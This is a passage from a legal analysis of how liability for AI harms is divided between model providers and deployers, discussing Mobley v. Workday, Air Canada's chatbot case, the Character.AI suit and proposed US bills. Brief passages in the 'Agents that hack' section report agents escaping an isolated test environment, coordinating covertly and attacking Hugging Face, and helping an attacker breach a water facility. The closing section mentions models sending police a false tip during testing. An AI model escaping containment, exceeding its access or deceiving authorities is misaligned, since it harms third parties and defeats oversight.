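Lin also explained which suppliers would not be agents. If an employer sorts applicants by birthdate in a spreadsheet and filters out everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker isn't its agent, because the spreadsheet takes no part in deciding whom to hire. An email company whose service carries the rejections isn't an agent either.

A general-purpose model falls between Workday's software and the spreadsheet. Suppose an employer connects a provider's model to its job applications and writes a system prompt telling it to pick the best ten. The model takes part in the decision because it compares candidates, but the provider only sold access to the model and never agreed to do anyone's hiring. A court that focused on the function the provider agreed to perform would probably treat it like the spreadsheet company, while a court that focused on who shaped the choice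 might treat it like Workday. If a software company built the screening tool on the provider's model and sold it to employers, that company would be the obvious agent.

Chang would decide whether a supplier is the employer's agent by how much weight its output carries in the hiring decision. If the software rejects people before any recruiter sees them, the supplier is an agent. If it only makes recommendations, the answer depends on whether recruiters really consider them or almost always approve them. To show that recruiters almost always approve them, a plaintiff might cite advertising that promises to cut the time recruiters spend on review, or figures showing that nobody below a certain score gets an interview. When an employer runs a model with published weights itself, Chang sees no agency, because the employer delegated nothing to the model's publisher.

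Several of Mobley's other claims failed in July 2024. Lin ruled that Workday wasn't an employment agency, because Mobley had found the jobs himself. His claims of intentional discrimination failed because he hadn't alleged facts showing that Workday meant to discriminate. His claim that Workday had aided discrimination under California law failed because he hadn't identified any employer that discriminated or alleged that Workday knew of the discrimination. Lin let him try that claim again. The claims that survived were for disparate impact, which means using a practice that disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it.

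The agency theory probably won't extend far beyond employment cases, because it depends on the words "any agent" in particular statutes. The father in the pharmacy example has no statute with that wording to rely on.

### Who configured Workday's software?

Workday has argued from the beginning that its tools vary from customer to customer. In 2024 Lin accepted that customers' preferences may cause some variation. But so many employers in different industries had rejected Mobley that Lin thought he had plausibly alleged that the tools shared a component that discriminated.

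In February 2025, Mobley asked to notify other applicants over forty so that they could join his age discrimination claim. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records that Lin granted preliminary permission in May, finding it plausible that a single policy had affected all of them. According to Chang, Workday had disclosed that about 1.1 billion applications went through its software in the relevant period. In July 2025, Lin extended the group to applicants whom employers had screened with HiredScore, a product of a company Workday acquired in 2024. Workday objected that HiredScore was a separate product with its own algorithms, but Lin deferred that argument. Workday could exclude a customer only by showing that the customer had received no scores or rankings, or had never used the AI features to score or screen anyone.

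Workday has also challenged the age claim on other grounds. HR Dive reports that it argued in January 2026 that federal age law protects employees, but not job applicants, from disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have taken that view. Lin disagreed, and in March Workday asked for permission to appeal on the point before the case ended. If an appeals court agrees with Workday, the largest part of the lawsuit could fail without any ruling on whether a software supplier is an agent.

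In June 2026 Lin allowed most of a revised complaint to proceed, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). One surviving claim is that the software uses signs such as gaps in work history to screen out people with disabilities. Workday had argued that California's discrimination law doesn't cover people outside the state applying for jobs elsewhere. Lin held that Workday could be liable under that law because it had allegedly taken part in the discrimination from its California headquarters. According to lawyers at Duane Morris, the plaintiffs had alleged that Workday designed, trained and operated its screening systems there. That reasoning depends partly on Workday running the software itself, so it would be much harder to apply to a company that published a model for others to download.

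Workday denies all of this. It told reporters that its tools consider only job qualifications and don't make hiring decisions "in California or anywhere else".

On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to stop applicants from suing as a group, and configuration was again central to its argument. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday says that two companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that each customer switches them on and configures them. It also says that each employer's recruiters and managers decide whom to reject, so a court would have to decide separately for each job whether Workday acted as the employer's agent. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, but Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of them.

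Workday says the plaintiffs' own statements describe the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. If that holds up, the number of rejections is weak evidence against the software. The similarity doesn't clear the software either, since most applicants for most jobs are turned down or hear nothing. Lin will hear both sides on March 9, 2027.

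Workday can argue that applicants' experiences differ too much for a group lawsuit because customers configure its software, but proof of that configuration may also help the applicants show that Workday is the employers' agent. Under ordinary agency law, an agent acts subject to its principal's control, and employers can't inspect how Workday's software scores anyone. Chang answers that employers keep a right of control even if they don't use it, because they can end the contract, turn off or reconfigure features, audit the results and overrule a rejection.

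Chang's argument applies too broadly, though, because a business has similar powers over much of the software it rents. The Wisconsin judges in the Arby's case also thought that the power to end a licence gave the company no control over daily work. Lin's order avoids this difficulty because it relies on the function that the employers handed over. If a higher court decides that "agent" requires ordinary common-law control, the plaintiffs will need an argument like Chang's, and it isn't clear that they would win.

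Chang also cites as support an October 2025 California regulation that defines an employer's agent much as Lin did and expressly covers automated decisions. The regulation came after Lin's order, so it is better evidence of her influence than independent support for her reading of federal law.

### The airline that blamed its chatbot

Jake Moffatt's claim against Air Canada ended in a finding of liability against the airline, which was the deployer. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied afterwards. Air Canada refused, citing a page on the same website where it stated that it gave no such refunds after travel.

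In February 2024 the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which handles small claims, ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, for negligent misrepresentation. This means carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it and suffers a loss as a result.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information provided by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the company was responsible for everything on it. Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, and Moffatt had no reason to think one part of the site was more reliable than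 another.

Nobody in the case considered who had configured the chatbot. Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal what kind of program it was, and the chatbot's supplier, if there was one, took no part. Moffatt used the chatbot in the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it may well have been an older kind of program that followed a script. The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind other courts.

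Even so, the pharmacy chain would find it hard to escape the tribunal's reasoning, because the chain put the assistant in front of customers and couldn't tell them to pursue the model instead. But the tribunal found Air Canada careless without seeing any evidence of how the airline had tested its chatbot. A chain that had asked its assistant several thousand questions and corrected the bad answers would have a defence that Air Canada never offered. The tribunal didn't have to decide whether a deployer is liable when it has been careful and the model is wrong anyway.

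The tribunal member also did not have to decide whether Air Canada could recover the money from whoever built the chatbot. That would have depended largely on the contract between them, and few companies would sue a supplier over C$650.

### Google as the maker of a component

In April 2023, Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, started using Character.AI, an app where people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters and celebrities. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleges that he became addicted to it, grew withdrawn and felt that he had fallen in love with a character from *Game of Thrones*. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with that character. Garcia sued Character Technologies, which made the app, along with its two founders and Google.

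Character Technologies was both the provider and the business running the service, so this case had no separate deployer. Users could give a character a name and a description, but Garcia alleged that the character's behaviour came mainly from the company's programming and training data.

Google's position was less clear. The founders had worked at Google on an earlier conversational model, LaMDA. Google declined to release it in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. The founders left to start their own company, and Google began supplying that company with cloud computing in May 2023. In August 2024, Google agreed to a $2.7 billion deal for a licence to the company's model and rehired the founders.

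In May 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) allowed two theories of liability against Google to proceed. The first treated Google as the maker of a component. Under Florida law, a company that supplies a part, such as a valve for another firm's boiler, is liable if the part is defective and causes the harm. It is also liable if it substantially participates in building the part into the finished product, and doing so makes the product defective and causes the harm.

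Google replied that it had neither made nor distributed the app, and that the complaint identified no Google part inside it. Judge Anne Conway agreed that it would not be enough if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to something Google had made public. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's development, and that the product would not have existed without Google's processors. Conway held that these allegations were sufficient.

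The evidence might not have supported that conclusion. Cloud companies rent processors to thousands of businesses, which seems a poor reason to call them component makers. Conway mentioned an earlier case in which a company had designed car seats jointly with Saturn, yet had not substantially participated in building them into the cars. Garcia's claim that the model originated at Google was more promising, but she would have had to prove it.

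The second theory was that Google had aided Character Technologies in distributing a defective product. This theory requires actual knowledge of the wrong and substantial help in committing it, and routine business services don't count as substantial help. Garcia alleged that Google's own employees had researched the dangers of its conversational models. Conway thought this could support an inference that Google knew the app was defective. She also distinguished Google's help from the services Twitter had offered to everybody, including terrorists, because Google had allegedly tailored its services to Character Technologies' needs.

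A model provider could face a similar claim if it learned that a particular deployer's service was hurting people and kept supplying that deployer. Knowing that its models sometimes invent doses would probably not be enough, but a hospital's report about the pharmacy chain's assistant might be. The rule therefore awkwardly favors providers that keep no logs and investigate no complaints, because they are less likely to learn the facts that would make them liable.

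Conway also treated the app as a product, at least where Garcia complained of its design rather than the ideas it expressed. She was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that the words a model generates are speech protected by the First Amendment. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that she dismissed only one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Google told Law360 that it "did not create, design, or manage" the app "or any component part of it".

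No jury considered that denial. In January 2026 the companies told the court they had agreed to settle with Garcia, and they also settled with families in several other states. Conway's order therefore remains a ruling on allegations that Garcia didn't have to prove. The companies didn't disclose the settlement terms, so the public doesn't know whether Google paid anything or how the companies divided the cost.

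#### Would the component theory help the father?

The component theory suits the pharmacy case better than it suited *Garcia*, because the provider supplied the part that produced the wrong dose. If the chain's prompt was sound, the father could argue that the model was a defective component, without showing that the provider controlled anything in the chain's shops. If the provider's engineers had helped design the assistant, he could add that they had substantially participated in building the model into it.

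He would still have to persuade a court that a model used over the internet is a product, and then show what made it defective. A single wrong answer from a model that usually gets doses right may not be enough.

The question would be harder if the provider had published the model's weights. Conway's remark about publicly available technology wouldn't necessarily protect a company that releases a model for anyone to download. She was discussing technology that was only similar to what was in the app, while a chain that runs downloaded weights is using the provider's actual model. Chang's view that publishers of weights are not agents wouldn't settle whether the provider is liable, because a component maker can be liable without being anyone's agent.

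### Suits with only one possible defendant

Some well-publicised cases offer limited guidance on sharing responsibility. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist used ChatGPT to research a lawsuit, and it falsely accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. The journalist realised within about an hour and a half that this was untrue. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. Chang contrasts the case with *Mobley* because the journalist chose the question, judged the answer and decided what to do with it. The pharmacy's customers are in a weaker position because they are asking about a dose they don't know. Defamation also has its own rules on fault and damage, so the ruling is a poor guide to claims for physical injury.

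In June 2026, a German court ruled on the AI summaries in Google's search results. It did not have to divide responsibility between a provider and a deployer, because Google both supplied the model and ran the service.

Other plaintiffs have sued a supplier without calling it an agent. In January 2026, job applicants in California sued Eightfold AI, whose software recommends candidates to recruiters, under the Fair Credit Reporting Act and a similar state law. Those laws impose duties on companies that compile reports on people, so the applicants don't have to show that an employer delegated its hiring to Eightfold. Chang thinks their lawyers chose these laws because Eightfold's software leaves the rejection to a recruiter. If so, how a supplier divides the work with its customers already affects which laws people use against it.

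### Control after these cases

Air Canada was liable because it ran the website that gave the wrong information. The claims against Workday and Google survived because of what each company had allegedly done itself, in screening applicants or contributing to an app. None of these courts asked whether one company controlled the other's daily operations, as a court would under the general control test in a franchise case. Their approach is closer to the specific control test because they concentrated on the activity that caused the harm, but they were deciding a company's responsibility for its own conduct rather than its liability for someone else's.

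The cases also give little support to a supplier or customer that argues the other had more control. Air Canada couldn't avoid liability by treating its chatbot as independent. Workday's customers may be able to configure its features, but the court has not yet dismissed the claims against Workday for that reason. Lin wrote that employers can't avoid liability by delegating their traditional functions, so an employer and its software supplier could both be liable for the same rejection. But these are only one small-claims decision and two sets of preliminary rulings, so another judge would have plenty of room to disagree.

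No court appears to have decided how to divide a loss between the provider of a general-purpose model and an independent business that configured it. Nor does any court appear to have decided a contribution claim between them, in which one wrongdoer that has paid the victim asks the other to cover its share. Contracts may be part of the reason, since a deployer that has promised to indemnify its provider has little to gain from such a claim, and companies that settle can divide the bill in private.

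The hearing in March 2027 may bring a court somewhat closer to dividing liability between a supplier and its customers. To decide whether the applicants can sue Workday as a group, Lin will have to consider how much each employer's settings affected what happened to them. But no employer is a defendant, so she won't have to assign anyone a percentage of the liability. A court hearing the father's case would have to decide what the provider owes when its model gave a wrong answer and the chain's prompt made that answer more dangerous.

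## How do American bills and statutes split liability?

Congress could settle by statute what the courts have left open, and its members have made at least six proposals. None had become law by early December 2026. The current Congress ends in January 2027, and sponsors will then have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Status | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE Act | Senator Cynthia Lummis | Introduced June 2025 | Protects developers when professionals use their tools |
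| AI LEAD Act | Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley | Introduced September 2025 | Makes developers, and some deployers, liable for defective AI |
| Trump America AI Act | Senator Marsha Blackburn | Discussion draft, March 2026 | Puts similar liability rules in a much larger package |
| Duty-of-care bill | Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar | Under negotiation in September 2026, with no published text | Makes developers of the most advanced models guard against catastrophes |
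| AI Agent Accountability Act | Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy | Announced October 1, 2026 | Punishes developers and operators of agents that hack |
| CLAIM Act | Representative Lori Trahan | Discussion draft, October 2026 | Makes developers liable for harm by their agents, even if they were careful |

### What a developer answers for under the AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, most directly addresses cases where a provider and a deployer both contributed to a harm. It would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue over them in federal court. In a one-page summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee, the sponsors argue that otherwise "society is left to pay the costs of companies' decisions". Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* traces part of the bill to a model law from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a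 group that drafts legislation for conservative state lawmakers. The bill refers to development where older product law refers to manufacturing.

A "developer" in the bill is anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system, which normally means the provider. The developer can be liable on four grounds: careless design, careless failure to give adequate instructions or warnings, a broken promise about the product, and a defect that makes the product unreasonably dangerous. Harm includes physical injury, property damage, financial loss, reputational damage and some kinds of distress.

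To prove careless design, the father in the pharmacy example would usually have to show that the provider could have adopted a reasonable alternative. He might point to a version of the model that refuses to give a dose unless it has been given a current leaflet. He would not need to show an alternative if the design was "manifestly unreasonable". A court could also infer a defect from the accident itself, if accidents of that kind ordinarily result from defects and this one did not result solely from other causes. A model that broke an applicable safety law would automatically count as defective, but obeying the law would only be evidence in the provider's favour.

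The provider couldn't defend itself by arguing that it never meant the model to invent doses, because the bill's definition of "design" includes "unexpected skills or behaviors". But the definition limits these to the usual results of the development process, so an answer that nobody could reproduce might fall outside it.

A claim that the provider failed to warn users requires proof that it knew of the risk or should have foreseen it. The provider needn't warn about dangers that are obvious to an ordinary user, though the bill presumes that no danger is obvious to a child. The third ground, a broken promise, would rarely help the father, since providers decline to promise that their models' answers are accurate.

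The fourth ground is strict liability, which applies even if the developer "exercised all possible care" and the victim never bought anything from the developer. The sponsors required a reasonable alternative design for the careless-design claim but not for this one, so a plaintiff's lawyer would plead strict liability first. The developer would reply that judges should read the requirement into both claims, because otherwise plaintiffs would have no reason to bring the harder one. The omission could decide many cases, though Congress could fix it by adding one sentence.

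The factory model also fits badly with a service that runs on the provider's own machines. Under the bill, liability depends on whether the product was defective at the time of "sale or distribution" and on what the developer knew when the product left its control. A hosted model arguably never leaves the provider's control, whereas downloaded weights leave it on a particular day. If a hospital had reported triple doses a week before the father's fall, he would argue that the provider was distributing the model afresh with every answer and so had to act on the report. The provider would argue that the relevant date was when it released that version.

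Individuals, groups of individuals, state attorneys general and the federal Attorney General could sue. Companies that suffered a loss apparently could not, although the bill's headings refer to "harm to business". Victims would have four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's section-by-section summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, the new rules would apply to any suit filed after enactment, even if the injury happened before then.

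### When a deployer counts as a developer

A deployer is liable as if it were the developer when it has substantially modified the product or has caused the harm by intentionally misusing it, contrary to its intended use, but not when it was merely careless.

A substantial modification is a deliberate change that "was not authorized or reasonably anticipated" by the developer when the product left its control. It must also change the product's purpose, use, function or design, or how people are meant to use it. A change that only reduces a risk doesn't count, so a pharmacy could add a warning without becoming a developer.

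The first condition most naturally means that the developer neither authorised nor anticipated the change. On that reading, a change that the developer forbade but could easily foresee is not a substantial modification. If a licence prohibits removing a model's safety training, but the developer knows that some users do it anyway, a deployer that removed it could argue that the developer had anticipated the change. A judge might avoid this result by reading the condition to cover any change that was either unauthorised or unanticipated, or by treating the deployer's conduct as intentional misuse.

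Fine-tuning raises the opposite problem. A provider that offers customers a fine-tuning service has authorised them to change the model. The first condition therefore isn't met, and the deployer isn't liable as a modifier, however much the model's behaviour changes. Under a separate clause, a use the developer intended is neither a modification nor a misuse.

Providers would have a strong reason to describe their intended uses narrowly. Google already forbids medical advice through its Gemini API, so a pharmacy chain that built its assistant on the API might be an intentional misuser from the first day. If a provider states no intended use, the court infers one from the market it targeted and how it distributed the product. The bill has no such rule for a provider that advertises to health businesses while its terms rule out medical use. Courts should probably consider the advertising in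 that case too, because otherwise a provider could sell to pharmacies and use its terms to shift liability to them.

The definitions give plaintiffs another way to argue that a deployer is liable. "Design" includes "training, testing, auditing, and fine-tuning", and anyone who designs an AI system is a developer. On a literal reading, a chain that fine-tunes a model is therefore a developer, whether or not the provider invited it to fine-tune. An AI system can also be an "application" that makes recommendations, so the pharmacy's assistant might be a separate product, designed by the chain, with the model as a component. Nearly every deployer that built anything would then be a developer, and the rules on substantial modification would rarely matter. A court would probably reject the literal reading for that reason, but a plaintiff would certainly try it if the provider were bankrupt.

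### Stand-ins, dismissals and void clauses

A deployer that did nothing to make itself liable can usually leave the case early. If the deployer asks, the court must dismiss it when the provider is a party, is subject to the court's jurisdiction, and can pay any likely judgment. This would spare a pharmacy with three shops a long trial about how another company trained a model.

If the provider isn't a party because it is insolvent, beyond the court's jurisdiction or can't otherwise be held to account, the deployer can be liable to the same extent as the provider would have been. Many states treat shops similarly when an injured customer can't sue a foreign manufacturer. The chain could owe the father $2 million for a defect it didn't cause and couldn't have found. It may then claim the money and its legal costs from the provider, but that won't help if the provider is insolvent.

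Foreign models make this a realistic possibility. The bill would require a foreign developer to name a permanent resident of the United States to receive legal papers. According to the committee's summary, a developer that didn't do so could not deploy its systems in the country. That would help a victim start a lawsuit, but it wouldn't remove weights already on thousands of computers or make a foreign court enforce the judgment. A chain choosing a free model from abroad would need to consider that it might be the only party left to sue.

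The bill would also override some of the contract terms that now favour providers. A developer couldn't hold a deployer to a clause that waives a right, rules out a court or procedure, or "unreasonably" limits liability for harm caused by the product. Similar rules would apply to the terms that customers accept. The chain would argue that a $120,000 cap is unreasonable when the injury cost $2 million. It might also avoid private arbitration.

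The chain's indemnity to the provider is harder to classify, because it doesn't limit what the provider owes the father. The chain could argue that the indemnity is a forbidden waiver of its own right to recover from the provider. That argument is plausible where the chain has stood in for a missing provider, since the bill expressly gives it a right to recover in that case. It is weaker in other cases, and it is odd that the sponsors didn't address indemnities by name.

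#### One confusing sentence about joint fault

If the provider sold a defective model and the deployer substantially modified or misused it, the bill allows a court to hold each company "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm" that its own conduct caused. This wording is in tension with itself, because joint and several liability isn't normally limited to each wrongdoer's portion.

If the chain is bankrupt, the father might be able to collect his whole loss from the provider, or only the provider's share. The committee's summary refers to joint and several liability without mentioning portions, which suggests that the sponsors wanted him to be able to collect the whole loss. But a court would start with the text, and a provider could fairly argue that this reading gives the word "portion" no effect.

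The repayment rules are also one-sided. A deployer can recover from a developer, up to the developer's share of the blame, but the rules don't provide for a developer that has paid the deployer's share. That developer would have to rely on whatever state law allows.

### The wrong dose under the bill

The table shows how the bill would apply to the four versions of the pharmacy story, assuming that the provider permits its model to give advice about medicines and can pay a judgment.

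| What went wrong | Provider | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| The chain's prompt told the model not to refer customers to a pharmacist | Liable if a reasonable design would have kept the referral despite the prompt | Probably not liable, because providers expect customers to write prompts |
| The prompt was sound and the model got the dose wrong | Liable if the father proves a defect or careless design | Not liable, and can leave the case |
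| Fine-tuning on the provider's service weakened a safeguard | Liable if it designed the model or the service carelessly | Not liable for a modification the provider invited, though a court might call it a designer |
| The chain ran downloaded weights | Liable for a defect that was in the weights at release | Not liable if it left them unchanged, even if it skipped reasonable checks |

The AI LEAD Act works best in the second version, where the father would recover nothing under the franchise tests. He could sue the company that trained the model without proving that it controlled the pharmacy, and the blameless chain would no longer be a defendant. The Act also changes the result in the fourth version. Under the control tests, a provider that gave up control of its model after release had an almost complete defence, but under the Act it is still responsible for what it released.

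The bill is weakest in the first version, where the chain could ask the court to dismiss it from the case even though it removed an obvious safeguard. If the provider's terms required a pharmacist to review every dose, as Anthropic's do, ignoring that condition might count as intentional misuse. Without such a term, the father would have to show that the provider should have built a model that kept referring customers even when told not to.

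He could still sue the chain for negligence under state law. The bill overrides state law only where the two conflict, and the dismissal rule applies to a "liability action", which the bill defines as one brought under its own provisions. So the better reading is that dismissal ends only the federal claim. A chain's lawyer would argue that Congress can't have meant to dismiss a deployer from the federal claim but leave it liable under state law. If a court agreed, the company most at fault might pay nothing.

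### Immunity when a professional uses the tool

Senator Lummis's bill, the RISE Act (*S. 2081*, 2025), would instead make a developer immune from civil liability for its product's errors when a learned professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the product to serve a client. Lummis reasons that professionals already have a duty to understand their tools, but need more information from developers to do so.

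To qualify for the immunity, a developer would have to release a "model card" before deployment, covering matters such as training data sources, test results, intended uses and known limitations. It must also release the model's specification. It may redact trade secrets unrelated to safety, but must justify each omission in writing. It must give professionals clear documentation on how the product fails and what it is suited for. The immunity would not cover recklessness, wilful misconduct, fraud or knowing misrepresentation.

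The daughter in the pharmacy example asked the assistant herself, so the RISE Act wouldn't protect the provider from her father's claim. If a pharmacist had instead asked the same model and passed on the answer, the provider would be immune even if it had trained the model carelessly, and the father could recover only from the pharmacist and the chain. Requiring a professional to check each dose would make injuries less likely, but the provider would be immune from liability for more of the injuries that still happened.

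That exchange is reasonable for errors a competent pharmacist would catch, such as a dose of three tablets when the leaflet lists one. It is much less reasonable for errors that look right. A pharmacist may know from the model card that the model sometimes overlooks kidney disease, but still have no way to tell whether it has done so in a particular answer.

The duty to update also leaves a gap. A developer has 30 days to revise its documents after it releases a new version or discovers a serious new kind of failure. If it misses the deadline, it loses the immunity only for harm that the missing update causes after that date. A provider that learned on June 1 that its model was tripling doses could wait until the end of the month to tell pharmacists, and anyone hurt in the meantime would have to prove recklessness. Thirty days is far too long when the provider could email a warning the same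 afternoon.

The bill was to take effect on December 1, 2025. Congress would at least have to change that date before passing it.

### Senator Blackburn's package

The Trump America AI Act's rules on dividing liability closely resemble those of the AI LEAD Act. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability, Section 230* (2026), developers would face claims for negligence, breach of warranty and strict liability. Deployers would be liable as developers if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it. Contract terms that unreasonably limit liability would be unenforceable. The law firm also reports that developers and deployers would be jointly and severally liable where both contributed to the harm. If the bill's text matches this summary, Blackburn has avoided the confusion over "portions".

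Her draft differs most in its other provisions. It would impose a duty of care on chatbots and treat a breach as an unfair or deceptive practice under federal consumer law. Two years after enactment, it would repeal Section 230, the statute that shields online services from most liability for what other people post. Lawyers disagree about whether Section 230 protects a company whose model writes the harmful words itself, and repeal would make the question moot. The package also covers children's safety, copyright and the electricity bills of data centres, so the liability rules could fail because of an unrelated dispute. Blackburn had not formally introduced the draft when Barnes & Thornburg wrote about it on March 20, 2026.

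### Agents that hack

A different kind of harm prompted the proposals of autumn 2026. In July, OpenAI agents that had escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment attacked Hugging Face. An investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that more than 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files (cited by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). About 700 of the agents carried out the attack.

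More cases came up at a Senate hearing that Hawley chaired on September 30. The most detailed public account, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026, in Chinese), reports that Hawley listed recent attacks on the Commerce and Education departments, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the Australian government, and company and university websites. Kurt Gaudette of the security company Dragos described a model that had guided an attacker into a water facility's control network and made more than 2,800 attempts to get past its logins.

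OpenAI was both the provider and the deployer in the Hugging Face case, so nobody had to divide responsibility between the two. The water facility's attacker was a criminal user separate from the provider. Neither incident resembles a case in which a pharmacy writes a bad prompt, so the bills that followed are less useful for ordinary injuries.

Hawley told the hearing that if an agent crashes a hospital's emergency room, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible". His bill with Murphy also covers users. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that he planned to make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment.

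As 葉 summarises it, the AI Agent Accountability Act would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute, and set a different standard for each party. An operator would face criminal and civil liability if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. A developer would face both if it failed to adopt reasonable safeguards when it knew or should have known that its agent could hack. The Justice Department and state attorneys general could bring cases. Because intent is hard to prove when a program chose the method, prosecutors would instead examine what the companies knew and did.

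This bill puts the heavier burden on the developer. A leading provider could hardly deny knowing that its models can hack, so its liability would depend almost entirely on its safeguards. The operator would be liable only if it knew what was likely to happen. Suppose the pharmacy chain tells an agent to find a scarce medicine, and the agent breaks into a wholesaler's system to reserve the last boxes. The chain would probably not be liable unless it had seen the agent do something similar before, while the provider would have to defend its safeguards. If the chain had removed those safeguards from a downloaded copy of the model, it would make more sense to judge the chain by the developer's standard.

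Reports conflict on whether the senators have introduced the bill. According to Hawley's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, they "announced" it on October 1. Graham (2026) wrote in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that they had introduced it. A day later, LaCasse wrote in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that they had announced plans to introduce it.

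Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, wanted Congress to go further. LaCasse reports that he suggested letting consumers sue both developers and deployers when an agent commits a cyberattack. He also recommended strict liability for both when an AI-related cyber incident leads to serious injury or death. A patient seriously hurt when an agent shut down a hospital's computers could then sue without first working out which company had been careless.

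Representative Trahan's draft Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act (press release, Targeted News Service) focuses on the developer. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, and Stanciuc adds that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. Such a law would help someone like the person who lost a place in an Australian fitness class to somebody's AI agent, had that happened in America. It is less clear whether it would help the father, because an assistant that only answers questions may not count as an agent.

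Even when the provider is strictly liable to the victim, the provider and the deployer still have to divide the damages between themselves. If a deployer gave an agent passwords it didn't need and switched off the approval steps, a provider that had paid the victim would want some of the money back from the deployer. If the provider had no right to recover it, the deployer would have less reason to be careful.

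The senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate framework on catastrophic risks the day Trahan released her draft, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The duty-of-care bill would also address catastrophic risks by requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing them, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The government could block the release of some models, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would apply only to the most advanced models, and Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as American companies that make them.

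A wrong dose for one man is not a catastrophe in this sense, so the duty wouldn't help the father. The bill could still hurt him, because the negotiators also planned to override state AI laws. Almost all the law he can rely on today comes from the states. He would need the final text to preserve ordinary negligence and product claims.

### Why the administration prefers the law as it is

Eastland reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, shares Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's preference for existing liability law over new rules. President Trump has added that the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand. On September 29 he presented a safety commitment signed by AI executives, which he called "morally binding". Ten days later his new Super Intelligence Force told companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, or face unspecified consequences.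 The Force was responding to Anthropic's disclosure that its models had, among other things, sent the police a false tip during testing.

There is a serious case for relying on liability. Judges can apply old principles to facts no legislator foresaw, and a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them without waiting for a regulator. Ohm, who wants new legislation, told the same Senate hearing that the common law is "flexible and adaptable" enough for new situations. Several Republican senators there also worried that regulation would slow American companies and help China.

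But lawsuits deter a company only if it expects to lose. If the provider and the deployer each expect the other to pay, both may spend too little on safety. The courts could eventually clarify who is liable, but *Mobley* has gone more than three years without reaching a trial, and companies can settle the most instructive cases before a court rules. Relying on existing law is also hard to reconcile with overriding state law, because negligence and product liability are mainly state law. Blackburn's draft avoids this contradiction by preserving "generally applicable law", including the common law.

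### What the states already require

The state law most relevant to the pharmacy case is California's Assembly Bill 316. Since January 1, 2026, it has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This applies to both the provider and the pharmacy chain, regardless of how much control each had. The law would bar Air Canada's chatbot defence in a California court.

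The statute leaves the other defences in place. The provider can still argue that it couldn't have foreseen the father's injury, that its model didn't cause it, or that the chain was more to blame. The chain can make the same kinds of arguments in its own defence. So the companies can still blame each other, though not the machine, and the statute gives a jury no guidance on how to divide the loss.

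Utah adopted a narrower version of the same idea in 2024. A business that breaks the state's consumer protection laws can't defend itself by arguing that generative AI made the offending statement. A Texas law in force since January 2026 is more favorable to suppliers. It bans developing or deploying AI for certain purposes, such as intentionally encouraging people to harm themselves, but a company isn't liable merely because somebody else used its system in a forbidden way. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so the father couldn't recover damages under it.

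Colorado went furthest in giving developers and deployers separate duties. Its 2024 act dealt with discrimination by AI systems that influence important decisions, such as those on jobs, housing, loans and health care. Developers had to take reasonable care against foreseeable discrimination and tell deployers about a system's uses and limits. Deployers had to manage the risk, assess the system's effects, tell people when it was involved in a decision and offer some of them an appeal. Only the attorney general could enforce these duties.

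The Colorado legislature postponed the act from February to June 2026 and then took up a narrower replacement. The 2024 version is therefore a better guide to how a legislature might divide duties than to what a Colorado business must do now.

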